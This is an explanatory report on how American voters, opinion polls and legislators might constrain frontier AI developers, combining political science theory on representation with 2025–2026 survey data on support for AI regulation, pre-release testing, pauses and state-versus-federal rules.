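# Voters, polling and legislators as constraints on AI developers in the United States

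## How could voters constrain an AI developer at all?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks on a computer. In the United States the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX also train large models. Voters don't elect the chief executives of these companies, and a customer who dislikes a company's safety record can do little more than cancel a subscription. Any public influence over how these companies build and release their models therefore has to come mainly through people who run for office.

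Voters seem able to constrain AI developers, though their opinions must pass through many steps before they change what a company does. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, several states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. Political scientists have studied most of the steps between public opinion and company behavior for decades, usually on subjects other than AI.

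### Who can bind a developer

Congress has the broadest power over AI developers. Under its authority to regulate interstate commerce, it can require tests, create a regulator, make companies liable for harm or forbid a release. It is also the hardest body to get to act, because a bill must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The president cannot pass laws but can veto bills, direct federal agencies by executive order and set the terms on which the government buys AI.

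State legislatures can regulate companies that do business in their state, even those with headquarters elsewhere, so a rule in one large state can shape a product that the company sells everywhere. Governors sign or veto the bills that legislatures pass. Cities and counties have little say over how a company trains a model, but they grant or refuse many of the permits for the data centres where the training happens.

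Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law, which it can do because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption where a company could not obey both laws at once, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room to add rules. An executive order normally cannot preempt state law without a statute behind it. Preemption matters here because bills often move faster in state legislatures, and Congress can block state laws without passing any federal rules to replace them. The moratorium that the Senate removed in July 2025 would have used preemption to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

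### Five links from voter to developer

Take a voter in Ohio who thinks AI companies should have to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. For that opinion to change anything at a company in San Francisco, five things have to happen:

1. People hold the opinion. Many respondents will answer a question on a subject they have never considered, and a change of wording can shift the answer.
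2. The opinion has salience, meaning that it weighs with voters when they choose a candidate. Our Ohioan may want testing and still pick a senator on prices, abortion or party.
3. A legislator expects to gain or lose votes by it. In a safe seat, or against an opponent with the same position, there may be nothing to gain or lose.
4. A law follows, or a threat of one that the company believes. The bill can die in committee or on the governor's desk, Congress can preempt it, and lobbyists can narrow it until it covers very little.
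5. The developer changes its conduct. It may find the fine cheaper than compliance, the agency may lack the staff to check, or the law may require only what the company already did.

For illustration, if each link held seven times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in six. Strong support in polls can therefore coexist with very little constraint on developers.

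Voters can also have influence without every step in this chain taking place. In the 1930s, Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, described what he called the rule of anticipated reactions, under which people with power adjust to what they expect others to do. A senator may drop a bill because of an attack advertisement that nobody has made yet. A company may publish a safety policy because it expects a law. In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), V. O. Key added the idea of latent opinion, which people do not yet actively hold but which an event or an opponent could stir up before the next election. Key thought politicians worried about it a good deal. Both ideas imply that voters have more power than a count of laws would suggest, but that this power is hard to observe because it leaves so little on the record.

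### What legislators do about voters

Much of the American work on legislators, the middle of the chain, starts from David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). Mayhew assumes that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the book calls this a simplification, but it is a useful one. Mayhew groups their activities into three kinds. They advertise, spreading their name while saying little about issues. They claim credit for benefits they can plausibly say they delivered, such as a dam. And they take positions, saying in public what voters would like to hear.

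Position taking is the difficult one for anyone hoping that public opinion will restrain AI companies. In Mayhew's account, voters reward members of Congress for the position itself, whether or not anything comes of it. A senator can get the full electoral benefit by denouncing the companies and co-sponsoring a bill that has no prospect of passing.

Voters also notice little of what legislators do. Most single roll-call votes draw no reaction from constituents, and the exceptions Mayhew gives are rare showdowns such as the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1963 and the civil rights votes of 1964 and 1965. A member's overall record matters more. Mayhew cites an estimate that an unusually liberal House Republican won at least 6 per cent more of the two-party vote than an extreme conservative would have won in the same district.

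Mayhew argues that members of Congress respond to the results of other politicians' elections. In the late 1930s, the first federal minimum wage bill was stuck in the House Rules Committee. Then two candidates who had campaigned for it won Senate primaries in Florida and Alabama, and members rushed to sign a petition to force the bill to the floor. It later passed. Mayhew calls polls suggestive but never conclusive, and says a cautious politician waits until a campaign has tested the issue. AI is a new subject, so legislators have had few such tests to go by.

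R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) argues that legislators anticipate the reactions of inattentive citizens as well as those who already have a view. Legislators estimate the potential preferences of inattentive citizens by asking what they would think if a bad result affected them and a challenger explained who was to blame. How much a legislator needs to fear this reaction depends on traceability. Voters can trace a harm to a legislator when they can perceive the harm, identify a government action that caused it, and see that their own representative contributed.

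Voters would struggle to trace severe harms from AI models to a legislator's decision. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients would notice. But to punish a senator for it, they would have to learn that a model was involved, that a bill would have required a safeguard, and that the senator opposed the bill. If the bill died in committee, there would be no vote to find. If a law prevented the attack, voters would not notice and so would not credit the legislators who supported it. A county board's vote to approve a data centre is far easier to trace, which is one reason to expect electoral pressure on AI to appear first on issues other than model safety.

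*The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a recent preprint, describes traceability as a prominent idea that researchers have seldom tested, so the theory deserves some caution.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) concludes that businesses have less influence over an issue when voters pay more attention to it. In the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, which decide who controls large companies and whether workers keep their jobs. The public rarely follows these rules, and parties and legislatures mostly stay away from them, so organised managers get to make them. He attributes the managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, and expressly not to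 campaign donations.

Legislators' deference to industry expertise is the part of the argument that carries over most easily to AI. Frontier developers know more about their models than any legislature does, and a committee drafting a technical definition under time pressure has to ask someone for help. The evidence comes from corporate control in Europe and Japan, so its application to American AI policy is still a hypothesis, though a good one. If it holds, voters should have the most influence on the parts of AI policy that reach the news and the least on thresholds, definitions and enforcement budgets.

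Ten years later, Culpepper (2021) examined in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* what happens when business issues draw public attention. He argues that voters affect a government only when it thinks they are paying attention, and because attention is limited, they can discipline policy on only a few issues at a time. Public attention does hurt business, partly by dividing it. After the financial crisis, Britain's large banks stopped working together once they saw that structural reform was coming, and each fought for its own exemptions. But public attention does not remove a company's power over a government that needs its investment. Hungary's populist government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks but let German carmakers, on which the country's growth depended, keep their deals. A state that relies on AI companies for growth could well treat them as Hungary treated the carmakers.

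### Do ordinary citizens have any influence?

Everything so far assumes that legislators respond to ordinary voters at least some of the time, but the best-known study of the question concluded that they hardly do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. They estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and added the positions of interest groups. On their own, average citizens' preferences predicted policy quite well. When all three were in one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. On this reading, ordinary people often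 get the policies they want, but they are "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory," according to a passage quoted in the summary of Gilens's *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015).

The two income groups want nearly the same things. Their preferences correlate at 0.94, so it is hard to measure their separate influence on policy. Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) reanalysed the dataset and found that when the groups disagreed, average citizens got their preferred outcome roughly as often as the affluent did. It also noted that the full model accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Peter Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) argued that even where the middle and the affluent diverge, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored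 the affluent.

The most damaging reply was Enns (2026), *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*. Gilens had also tested his claim using only the policies on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns showed that this step creates a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present within each of two groups weakens or reverses when an analyst combines them.

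In a hypothetical example, every ten points of extra support among the poor raises a policy's chance of adoption by five points. Policies that are more popular with the rich than with the poor also get a ten-point advantage, for whatever reason. Support among the poor will tend to be lower for those policies, perhaps averaging 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the others. The advantage then exactly offsets the effect of the lower support, so both sets of policies have the same average chance of adoption. An analyst who pools them sees a much weaker relationship between support among the poor and adoption, and concludes that the poor hardly matter, even though their support raises the chance of adoption within each set.

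Enns argues that preferences in these data overlap too much to rank the income groups by influence, so he does not claim to have shown that their influence is equal. When he compared the public as a whole with organised interests, policy tracked both. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026) that rich people still seem to rule, whatever the regressions show. Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply near the top. The data cannot settle this, because the "affluent" are families with incomes of about $155,000 a year in 2022 dollars, which Enns compares to two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Majority support for AI regulation may still have some influence despite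 Gilens and Page's findings, but their critics have not shown that it can prevail over a few of the richest companies in the world.

One result is consistent with both sides of the argument and gives a rough base rate for interpreting AI polls. By Bashir's count, when at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened within four years 47 per cent of the time. For the affluent, the figure was 52 per cent. When neither group favoured a change, it still happened 23 per cent of the time. Overwhelming middle-income support therefore roughly doubled the chance of a change, to just under half.

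### Telling electoral pressure from other causes

Electoral pressure is the effect that the prospect of gaining or losing votes has on a politician's choices. It is hard to demonstrate because other motives can lead to the same decision. A senator who votes to protect state AI laws may fear the voters, believe in the powers of the states, be doing what a union or a child-safety group asked, or think the laws are right.

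Researchers usually separate these motives by looking for variation. Larry Bartels's *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (1991) examined how representatives' positions on the 1982 defence budget related to opinion in their districts at the start of the Reagan defence build-up, when public demand for more military spending was strong. The same approach can be applied to AI, where each motive produces a distinct pattern.

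| Motive | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral pressure | Members in close races, or with constituents who care about AI, move first and furthest. Positions shift after an election result. | Retiring members and members in safe seats act the same way. |
| Defence of state powers | The member resists preemption in other fields too. | The member has backed preemption elsewhere, for example on data privacy. |
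| Organised interests | The member's position follows the groups' requests and shifts when they do. | The member defies the groups that supply money and endorsements. |
| Conviction | The position came before public attention and holds when it costs votes. | The position appears only once it is popular. |

These motives overlap in practice. Interest groups often work by threatening a member's re-election, and the threat can succeed on the group's reputation alone, whether or not it is deserved. After Senator Joseph Tydings of Maryland lost his seat in 1970, he tended to blame the gun lobby, and the lobby was happy to take the credit, according to an account that Mayhew quotes. One of Tydings's strategists said nobody sane would take on gun control again.

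A near-unanimous vote is almost useless for this test, because members with every kind of seat and motive voted the same way. The vote may also have had no political downside for them. In early 1973, 76 senators backed a measure tying Soviet trade to emigration rights, and one of them explained that there was no political advantage in staying off the list. Choices that did have a political downside, such as voting against a party leader or a large donor, are better evidence, and so is what members were willing to accept before they knew which side would win.

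Showing that a law changed a developer's behavior also takes a comparison. A company that publishes a safety plan after a state requires one may be obeying the law, reassuring its customers or continuing an existing practice. Looking at what the company did before the bill was introduced, and at what its competitors do where no such law applies, can help distinguish these explanations.

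## What do Americans tell pollsters about regulating AI?

Most Americans who answer polls want more regulation of AI. Nearly every pollster who asked about it in 2025 and 2026 got that result, regardless of who funded the poll. But the majority ranged from a little over half to nearly nine in ten, depending on the wording of the question and the kind of rule it described.

### Regulation in general

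One of the fairest questions is whether the government has done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center put it to a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent said too little, 26 per cent said about the right amount and 8 per cent said too much. Even among the small group who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43 per cent said too little.

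*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans that October, in which 76 per cent said the government was doing too little. Daily users of AI were nearly as likely to say so (73 per cent) as people who never use it (76 per cent).

A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News on May 15–18, 2026. Seventy-seven per cent thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. When asked what the rules should put first, 80 per cent chose protecting the public and 19 per cent chose promoting innovation.

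For *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), Verasight asked 2,840 registered voters in April 2026 how much AI regulation they wanted. Of these, 57 per cent wanted significant regulation, 34 per cent some and 9 per cent minimal. Support for regulating AI could therefore be reported as 91 per cent or 57 per cent, depending on whether those who wanted only some regulation are counted.

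### Testing before release

Americans still support regulation when pollsters ask specifically about safety tests before release, but they care who runs the tests. Gallup surveyed adults in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run the tests, 48 per cent wanted the government to, and 37 per cent the companies. Respondents could name more than one.

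The highest figures come from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18–19. In it, 89 per cent of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

A week earlier the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, had asked 1,007 likely voters online about similar ideas. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports lower support. Respondents favoured mandatory safety testing before release by 71 per cent to 13, and required government review over voluntary review by 65 to 22. Federal testing for national-security risks was supported by 59 per cent and opposed by 23 per cent.

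Americans seem to support testing AI more than they support having officials do it. In October 2026 Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked respondents to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. In its report, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48 per cent picked independent experts and 33 per cent a new federal agency. But MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey from about the same time in which 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, a figure that the word "bipartisan" probably raised.

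### Slowing down and stopping

Nearly the same share of Americans objected to the speed of AI development in two high-quality surveys taken seven months apart. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults on February 17–23, in which 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right, 2 per cent said too slowly and 16 per cent weren't sure. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC Center, 2026), 64 per cent of 2,140 adults surveyed on September 24–28 said it was developing too fast. In the same poll, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the news story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

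Support for halting AI development varies widely with the alternatives pollsters offer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove safety. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, gave respondents four options. In that poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

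The AI Policy Institute ran the most useful comparison, because it asked the same sample to weigh a ban against two alternatives. The ban would stop companies from building systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21.

| Pollster | What respondents could choose | Share for stopping |
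|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Whether to support an immediate pause | Just under 67% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop, slow down or two other answers | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

About a fifth to a third of Americans want a halt when a milder option is available. Many of the rest will accept one if the only alternative is to do nothing.

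### States or Washington

Polls on who should write the rules seem to conflict. Annenberg found that 52 per cent would have the federal government take the lead over the states. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that 1,001 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 split almost evenly between the tech industry (28 per cent), state governments (26) and Congress (24), with 11 per cent choosing the president. The following May, Fox News let people assign a great deal of responsibility to more than one body, and 54 per cent assigned it to the industry, 51 per cent to the federal government and 39 per cent to the states.

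Voters can prefer federal leadership and still oppose preemption when no federal rules exist. In an AI Policy Institute poll of likely voters, only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, and even among Republicans the figure was 20 per cent. Half of all respondents would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, and 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority. It would be equally fair to add the first two and report that 66 per cent would accept an end to state rules once Congress has acted. On these numbers, a moratorium without a federal standard is very unpopular, but a federal law that replaced state laws with real requirements might not be.

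### The price of falling behind China

In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Nine per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. Opponents of regulation often argue that it would hand the lead in AI to China. In Fox's December poll, about eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully, and two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

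Unlike the other two pollsters, the commercial firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026 whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if that meant China might win. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still preferred stricter rules. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, but that is a weaker result than a year earlier, when majorities in both parties chose stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. The wording changed between the two surveys, so Republicans may have cooled on regulation or may only have reacted to the mention of China.

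When AP-NORC asked people to rate the government's priorities one at a time, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

### Party and time

Democrats generally want regulation more than Republicans do, but the gap varies by question. Annenberg found a 24-point gap on whether the government has done too little (77 per cent of Democrats, 53 per cent of Republicans), and AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast. Gallup found a gap of only 9 points on keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, and Fox found 6 points on putting the public ahead of innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support a formal review before release (66 per cent to 64 per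 cent).

The partisan gaps are widest when people judge how things are going under a Republican president and narrowest when they choose a principle. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* points the same way. It compares answers from 2024 and February 2026 on whether the US government can regulate AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. The obvious explanation is that the presidency changed hands in between.

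67 per cent of Americans lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, more than the 59 per cent who lack confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Many people who want more regulation must therefore doubt that the government would do it well. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

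Demand for regulation has probably grown over the past year, though from a high base. In a YouGov survey from September 2024, 72 per cent already wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to a compilation of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). Navigator Research, which has repeated the same question over time, found that support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66 per cent. The University of Southern California's figure in the autumn was 11 points higher than Annenberg's in the spring, but the two surveys used different samples, so the difference can't establish a trend.

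Americans' views of AI itself have become more negative since 2025. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the share was 53 per cent. In Gallup's longer series, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent say AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025 but no higher than the 40 per cent in 2023.

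### An experiment with invented proposals

Ordinary polls ask one question at a time, so researchers can learn little from them about which features of a rule matter most to people. A conjoint experiment measures this by showing each respondent pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features and asking which proposal they prefer. Because the features are random, researchers can estimate the effect of one feature, averaged over all the others, by comparing how often people choose proposals that have it with how often they choose proposals that don't.

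Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in seven countries in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents, 2,012 of them in the United States. Each proposal had three features:

- its purpose, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation;
- its makers, either government authorities or technology firms;
- its level, national or international.

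Every respondent judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

Among American respondents, a safety purpose raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 16.8 percentage points, while having technology firms write the rules lowered it by 2.8 points. Making the rules international had no statistically detectable effect (0.4 points). Together, these effects imply that respondents would choose a national, government-made safety rule about 60 per cent of the time. They would choose a national, industry-made innovation rule, which Lundgren and Tallberg consider close to current US policy, about 40 per cent of the time. The rule's purpose accounts for about 17 points of the 20-point difference.

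Americans' preference for safety was stronger than the seven-country average of 12.5 points but weaker than in Britain (22.2) or Germany (21.0). In China the effect was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

In the pooled results, respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and a safety purpose raised the rating by only 0.22 of a point. Although people picked safety when they had to choose, they liked the innovation proposals almost as much. The effect of a safety purpose was also 8.5 points smaller among respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of these. If legislators do listen more to the affluent, as Gilens and Page argued, they will hear a somewhat weaker demand for safety than the polls suggest. However, this group was more supportive than others of having governments write the rules.

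The experiment was also narrow. Every proposal it tested was a form of regulation, none came with a cost, and none dealt with how companies train or release frontier models.

### Weak points in the evidence

Some respondents will agree with almost any statement a pollster reads them, a habit known as agreement bias. The AI Policy Institute's survey contains three agree-or-disagree statements, including one that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 to 86 per cent of respondents agreed with each one. When the institute asked people to choose between two approaches to federal oversight, 62 to 78 per cent chose the stricter one.

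Part of that drop is probably agreement bias, but the institute changed the subject of its questions as well as their format, so nobody can say how much. The lowest figures, 59 to 71 per cent, came from questions on whether people supported or opposed a single proposal, which also make it easy to say yes. The content of the proposals must therefore account for some of the difference. Annenberg's question and the choices in the conjoint experiment avoid agreement bias because neither has a statement to agree with.

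One-sided wording can be easy to spot. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress had a polling firm ask 2,000 adults whether people could use AI in dangerous ways, with weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63 per cent said yes. The firm also asked whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before release, and few people seem likely to say no to that.

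Gallup asked whether the government should *maintain* rules for AI safety, which implies that such rules already exist. A respondent could say yes because they favored the status quo, without wanting a new law.

Sponsors also choose what to ask about, which can tilt their polls towards their own views without any falsification. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, found that 72 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, and that the same share were concerned about the government regulating it (FIRE, 2026). Few safety groups ask whether people are concerned about regulation.

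Independent pollsters' results are close to the campaigners'. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81 per cent of respondents in toss-up House districts and competitive Senate states favoured guardrails. Fox News, which has no stake in AI safety and asked a much plainer question, found that 80 per cent favoured putting the public first.

The quality of the samples varies too. Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels by random sampling, and Fox draws names at random from a voter file. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people volunteer for, often for small rewards, as did Lundgren and Tallberg. Weighting can match such a panel to the population on age, race or past vote, but it can't guarantee that the volunteers think like everyone else. A 4-point margin of error therefore understates the uncertainty in these polls.

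Some panelists barely read the questions. Lundgren and Tallberg hid an instruction in one of their questions to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 43.5 per cent of the Americans failed to follow it. That share is alarming, though the test was demanding. When they excluded everyone who failed, across the seven countries, the preferences were slightly stronger, so careless answers seem to have weakened the measured preferences rather than produced them.

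The most serious objection is that people know little about the subject. In Verasight's June survey, 89 per cent backed independent review, but 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with a dispute between the government and Anthropic over a model's safety to say whom they trusted more. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three easy questions, including which of Anthropic, Maersk, Rio Tinto and Allianz was an AI company. Only 23 per cent across the seven countries got all three right. In March 2026, 27 per cent of Americans said they had never used AI tools (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

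Better-informed people are more likely to support regulation, which suggests that the support does not come from ignorance. People who passed Lundgren and Tallberg's quiz were more supportive, after allowing for age, education, income and other traits. Verasight likewise found that 71 per cent of people who had voted in a 2024 primary wanted significant regulation, against 57 per cent of the whole sample, though primary voters are unusual in other ways.

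### What holds up

Most Americans favour more regulation of AI, even if we exclude polls by advocacy groups and questions that can be answered by agreeing. Annenberg, using balanced answers and a representative sample, found 65 per cent support overall and 53 per cent among Republicans. Fox found that voters put protection ahead of innovation by four to one. In the conjoint experiment, Americans chose safety when the researchers randomly varied the other attributes. Change Research found an overall majority for regulation even with an explicit warning about China, although among Republicans it reports only that supporters outnumbered opponents.

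Support for particular measures is much less firm. The 89 per cent for independent review is a weak basis for a bill, because majorities for testing shrink as the government's role in it grows. The two-thirds for a pause is also a weak basis, because most of those respondents would accept standards instead. A legislator can reasonably conclude that a vote for safety rules would agree with most constituents' stated views. None of these questions measures whether those constituents would notice the vote or care enough to change their own.

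## Do people vote on AI, or only answer questions about it?

About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, but hardly any name it when pollsters ask about the country's biggest problem. AI could still affect elections, because a small group that votes on an issue can matter more than a majority that has an opinion on it but votes based on other issues. Most of the evidence that such a group exists for AI comes from people's predictions of how they would vote.

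### Where AI ranks

Every month Gallup's interviewers ask "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and record whatever people say. In July, 28 per cent of the 1,200 adults surveyed named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration, 11 per cent the economy in general and 11 per cent the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", drew less than 0.5 per cent, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table shows that it never rose above 1 per cent between the spring and September.

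A new worry can show up in these answers quickly. In February 2026 almost nobody named war in the Middle East, but by April, after the war with Iran had begun, 8 per cent did. The share naming fuel prices rose from almost nothing to 4 per cent by May. The share naming AI hardly changed over the same months, although AI was in the news throughout.

Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) reports responses to a question closer to an actual campaign. In July the center asked registered voters to name the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Twenty-nine per cent gave an economic answer and 9 per cent said government ethics and reform. The center listed answers given by as few as 4 per cent of voters, and AI was not among them.

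AI ranks higher as an issue when people choose from a list. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, found early in the year that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* notes that this put AI ahead of guns, climate change, abortion and gas prices. The lead over gas prices probably didn't last. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that most voters were worried about gas prices by election day.

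*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the Blue Rose report as a Democratic messaging document because the report's last slide is about finding the AI rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats. That is a good reason to distrust the report's choice of messages, but a weaker reason to distrust its ranking, since a firm advising candidates needs to know what voters care about.

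AI was a middling concern for parents in a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) report that 38 per cent of registered voters with children at home worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects, the same share as worried about the country's political direction. More worried about their children's health (51 per cent) and safety from crime (50 per cent), and fewer about climate change (21 per cent).

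None of this had put AI near the top of voters' concerns by the autumn. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig 2026, for Pew) and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad 2026, for Gallup) both report pre-election surveys in which the economy came first. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Among people who voted in November, about four in ten told the AP Voter Poll that the economy was the most important issue and about three in ten said the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

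### Why the two methods disagree

Suppose a call-centre worker fears that a chatbot will replace her. When Gallup phones and asks her to name the country's biggest problem, she may say "jobs", and Gallup will count that answer under unemployment. When Blue Rose shows her a list with AI on it, she can mark AI as important. The list reminds her of the subject and gives her a name for it.

Gallup's figures could therefore understate concern about AI, but not by much. Between January and July, never more than 3 per cent of respondents named unemployment or jobs. The gap between rich and poor, where Gallup might count someone angry at AI billionaires, also peaked at 3 per cent. Even if half the people in both categories had AI in mind, which seems generous, AI would still be a minor issue.

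When people can rate each item on a list separately, they don't have to give anything up, which helps explain AP-NORC's high figure for keeping AI under human control. In a ranking, an issue's place depends on how the pollster divides up the others. Blue Rose listed gas prices and child care separately, and a shorter list with a single entry for living costs would have changed AI's rank. Issues near the bottom also have the most room to rise, and ranks don't show how far apart two issues are.

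Neither method quite measures salience, which is how much an issue affects a voter's choice of candidate. A voter might consider AI the country's gravest problem and see no difference between the two candidates on it. The parties don't offer much guidance. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI, while an AP-NORC poll the same month put Democrats two points ahead.

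When politicians act on how they expect voters to react, their beliefs about voters matter more than what voters tell pollsters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staffers surveyed in April 2026 picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three per cent picked inflation and the cost of living, while 6 per cent picked AI or data centres, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats on AI. Few staffers, then, were probably warning their bosses that spring that people would vote on AI. They could have been wrong about voters, since only 5 per cent picked voting rights and protecting democracy, which turned out to be the top issue for about three in ten voters.

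### How a minority can outvote a majority

An issue can hurt a candidate even if few voters consider it important. The effect depends on how many people on each side would change their vote over it. The numbers that follow are invented.

In a hypothetical two-candidate race, 70 per cent of voters favour regulating AI and 30 per cent oppose it. One candidate is for regulation and the other is against. Because of this issue alone, 3 per cent of the voters who favour regulation switch to the pro-regulation candidate, and 1 per cent of those who oppose it switch to the anti-regulation candidate. Out of every 100 voters, the pro-regulation candidate gains 2.1 and loses 0.3, a net gain of 1.8. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by twice as much, or 3.6 points, which would decide many close races.

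If 10 per cent of the opponents switch, while the supporters behave as before, the pro-regulation candidate loses three voters in every 100 and gains 2.1. The margin moves 1.8 points against that candidate, although a poll would still show 70 to 30 for regulation.

If 70 per cent of voters support a policy and 30 per cent oppose it, the two sides cancel out when 3 per cent of supporters and 7 per cent of opponents switch candidates over it. Opponents move more votes whenever they are more than two and a third times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue. A voter who stays at home counts for half as much as one who switches, because their candidate loses a vote but the other candidate doesn't gain one. Gun control is the usual American example of a popular policy with more determined opponents.

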